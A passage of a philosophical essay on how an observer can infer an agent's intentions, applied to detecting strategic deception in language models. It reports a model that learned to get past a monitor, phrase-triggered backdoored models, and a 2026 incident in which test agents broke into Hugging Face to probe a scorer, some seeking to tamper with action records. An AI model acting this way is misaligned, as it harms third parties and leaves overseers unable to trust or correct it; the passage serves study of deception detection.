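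A follower of Dennett or Davidson might say that the absurd pairs were never serious rivals. If attributing a desire means interpreting someone as broadly rational, a courier who reliably delivers parcels can't want above all to avoid delivering them. This seems a good reply to the reversed courier. It helps less with ordinary failings, where the interpreter still has to decide which of a person's actions are mistakes, and more than one explanation may remain. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such judgements vary between cultures, and that people can change their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

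### Bratman's video-game player

Even an observer who knows an agent's beliefs and competence may be unable to identify an intention from what the agent works towards. The traveller who tried for seats on two flights was a version of Bratman's best-known example, in which an ambidextrous man plays two video games at once, trying to hit a target with a missile in each. The games are linked so that hitting one target ends both, and if he is about to hit both targets at once, the games shut down and he hits neither. He knows this, but thinks he has a better chance of hitting a target if he plays both games.

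Suppose he would hit a target with a probability of 0.5 if he concentrated on it, and hits each with a probability of 0.4 when he plays both games. The intention-quotient and scope of agency are then as follows:

| Outcome | Lowest | Actual | Highest | Quotient | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He hits target 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| He hits target 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| He hits one or the other | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

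By the thresholds in the car study, there is evidence that he intends to hit each target. But he knows he can't hit both, so according to Bratman he intends neither in particular, as with the two flights, though he may well intend to hit one or the other.

Bratman says that the player *endeavours* to hit each target. He has what Bratman calls a guiding desire, which makes him aim carefully and correct his shots as an intention would. But he doesn't have to make a guiding desire consistent with the rest of his plans. If he intended to hit target 1, he would treat the matter as settled and stop firing at target 2, which can only get in the way. An observer who looks at each hand separately sees two equally determined attempts and misses this difference. (If McCann is right that the demand for consistency has exceptions, the player does intend to hit each target, and the quotient gives no wrong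 answer here.)

### Changing the situation

An observer who can run experiments doesn't have to wait for a revealing action. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss how experiments might help detect strategic deception in language models, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A false answer presents the same problem as the courier's route, since the model may believe the truth and aim to mislead, or believe its answer and aim to inform. Smith and colleagues think telling these apart is difficult at best, and may be impossible in principle for current models.

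Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second, simpler explanation becomes more likely. With a language model, researchers can rewrite the prompt to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its answers change accordingly.

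Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language. This could be a plan to get past the monitor or a habit of describing certain people harshly. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely. If the model were told that nobody was monitoring it and still described those applicants in the same way, that would count against the plan.

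Such experiments can mislead. A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, so that its false answer is honest. A model asked to play a deceptive character may be deceiving somebody, or may only be following instructions in a piece of fiction. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

Changing the situation in an experiment of this kind reveals more of an agent's policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the entire policy. The experiment helps him only if he also assumes that the agent will respond fairly sensibly to the change, as the courier does when she finds the ferry running.

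### The agent's own statements

The observer could also ask the courier whether she thinks the ferry is running. If she answered honestly, he would know which column of the table she is in and could then infer her aim from her route. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) investigates a similar approach for language models by testing whether the beliefs attributed to a model predict what it does in new circumstances. It finds that the probabilities models state are relatively good measures of their beliefs, especially for the most capable models. The tests use simple decision problems, which are only a small part of what people use language models for.

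This result is useful because it could settle one of the unknowns. But it is least reliable when an agent is trying to deceive the observer, which is when the observer needs it most. A courier who wants to be held up has a reason to lie about the ferry, and a model that aims to mislead might also misstate its beliefs.

Statements about intentions are harder to use. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute about whether language models have communicative intentions. Montemayor argued that GPT-3, a model from 2020, had none because it had no communicative goals and couldn't take part in purposeful joint activity. Attah replied that language models may have them in a weak sense, which requires only some freedom within a system of choices. If Montemayor's argument also holds for newer models, a model that produces the sentence "I intend to finish this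 report" is not telling anyone what it intends. The sentence might still help predict what the model will do, and an observer can test this without settling the dispute.

People can also be sincerely wrong about why they acted. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but hardly anyone gave its position as the reason.

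Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which can reveal more than an explanation given afterwards. Smith and colleagues think researchers can reasonably use this written reasoning to label examples of deception in current models, but doubt it will always be enough.

### Internal states

The designer of a program with a stored plan knows which part of memory holds the intention. The internal states of a trained neural network have no such labels, but researchers can look for patterns in them that accompany deception. A reliable detector of these patterns could catch a model whose behaviour and statements were both misleading.

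To find out whether a detector is reliable, however, researchers need examples they already know are deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples don't yet exist for strategic deception, because labelling them requires knowing what the model believes and wants. They discuss models trained to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Later work suggested that such a model may only be carrying out a conditioned reflex. A detector that works on it might have learned to recognise the reflex, and might miss a model that deceives according to a plan.

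Internal evidence can still show whether a simple mechanism produces a seemingly complex behaviour. If one does, the behaviour is less likely to have been planned. To identify an intention in Bratman's sense, researchers would have to find a state that lasts from decision to action and excludes incompatible options, rather than just a pattern that accompanies the action. They would also have to show that altering this state changes what the system goes on to plan.

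### Motives in the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines, among other things, why they did it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote while working.

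The agents had found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks as intended, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted these answers. Instead of just submitting them, many agents put great effort into learning about the scoring. From this behaviour alone, an observer who assumed that the agents' beliefs were true might have concluded that they didn't care about passing. But the agents' written reasoning showed that they falsely believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

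METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand the scorer, rather than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer in their reasoning, and 89 showed an interest in solutions or in records of other attempts at the tasks. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR also says that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

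METR is also cautious about these figures because other AI agents did the classification and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. They found that the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the incident, often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. However, the agents that wanted to tamper with the record of their actions showed no interest in tampering with their written reasoning, which is some reason to trust that reasoning.

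METR had no access to the main model involved, so it could not rerun that model under different conditions. For example, it could not test whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if someone had given them the scorer's code at the start.
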